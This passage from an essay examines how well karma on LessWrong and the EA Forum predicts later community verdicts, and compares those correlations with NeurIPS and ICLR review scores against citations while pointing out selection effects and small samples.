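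The Review is better at finding posts with too little karma than posts with too much. A post that was popular for bad reasons may never be nominated, and so never be judged. A commenter on the announcement of the 2024 Review also pointed out that a critical review can be the one review a bad post needs to reach the final vote, which gives people who dislike a post a reason not to review it. One user proposed a separate "anti-review" of posts that had many upvotes but turned out to be false or confused. Another replied that subtracting the Review's results from the list of highly upvoted posts would already identify them. However, this method can't show whether a post without nominations was overrated or just overlooked.

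### Two checks from the EA Forum

The EA Forum held a similar vote on the best posts of its first decade. *Karma Police* compared the ranks of the top 150 posts in that vote with their ranks by karma, adjusted because older posts had fewer potential voters. The correlation was 0.47.

The karma list covered only the top 371 posts, and more than half of the 150 weren't on it. *Karma Police* gave every missing post a karma rank of 1,000. The 0.47 therefore depends heavily on whether a post made the karma list, and a different invented rank would have given a different figure. Because the comparison started from the winners of the later vote, it also left out posts that had high karma but did badly in hindsight.

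Another EA Forum user compared karma with the researcher Nuño Sempere's estimates of the impact of eight posts that had won an early forum prize. The correlation was 0.4, but with so few posts, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9. The estimates were one person's opinion, and the comparison left out posts that hadn't won a prize.

The same comparison suggested that karma compresses large differences in value into a small range. The fitted line gave a particularly valuable paper about 475 karma, while the user who fitted it thought something like 10,000 would be right. Each reader can add only a few points to a post, however important it is, so this problem would remain even if karma ranked every post correctly.

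### Why the figures can't be ranked against each other

| Filter | Later verdict | Items compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 scores | Citations after seven years | 414 accepted papers | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014 scores | Citations after seven years | 680 rejected papers | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020 scores | Citation rate after about a year | All submissions | 0.46 |
| ICLR 2025 scores | Citations after 17 months | 126 papers with widely spread scores | 0.57 |
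| LessWrong karma | Review vote on posts from 2018 | About 74 finalists | 0.36 |
| EA Forum karma | Vote on the forum's first decade | Top 150 in the later vote | 0.47 |
| EA Forum karma | One researcher's impact estimates | 8 prize winners | 0.4 |

Karma's 0.36 on LessWrong is higher than the 0.05 for NeurIPS review scores and lower than the 0.57 for ICLR, but both differences mostly reflect which items the researchers included. The gap between the two conferences is larger than any gap between karma and review scores.

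Matching the ranges would not be enough, because the later verdicts differ too. Citations are a fairly independent check on peer review, since the people who cite a paper usually had no part in reviewing it, but they are a poor measure of rigour and acceptance itself affects them. Voters in the LessWrong Review judge directly whether a post was valuable, which is a better question, but they are much the same people who gave the post its karma. If the community still believed a post's mistake a year later, the Review would therefore count that in karma's favour.
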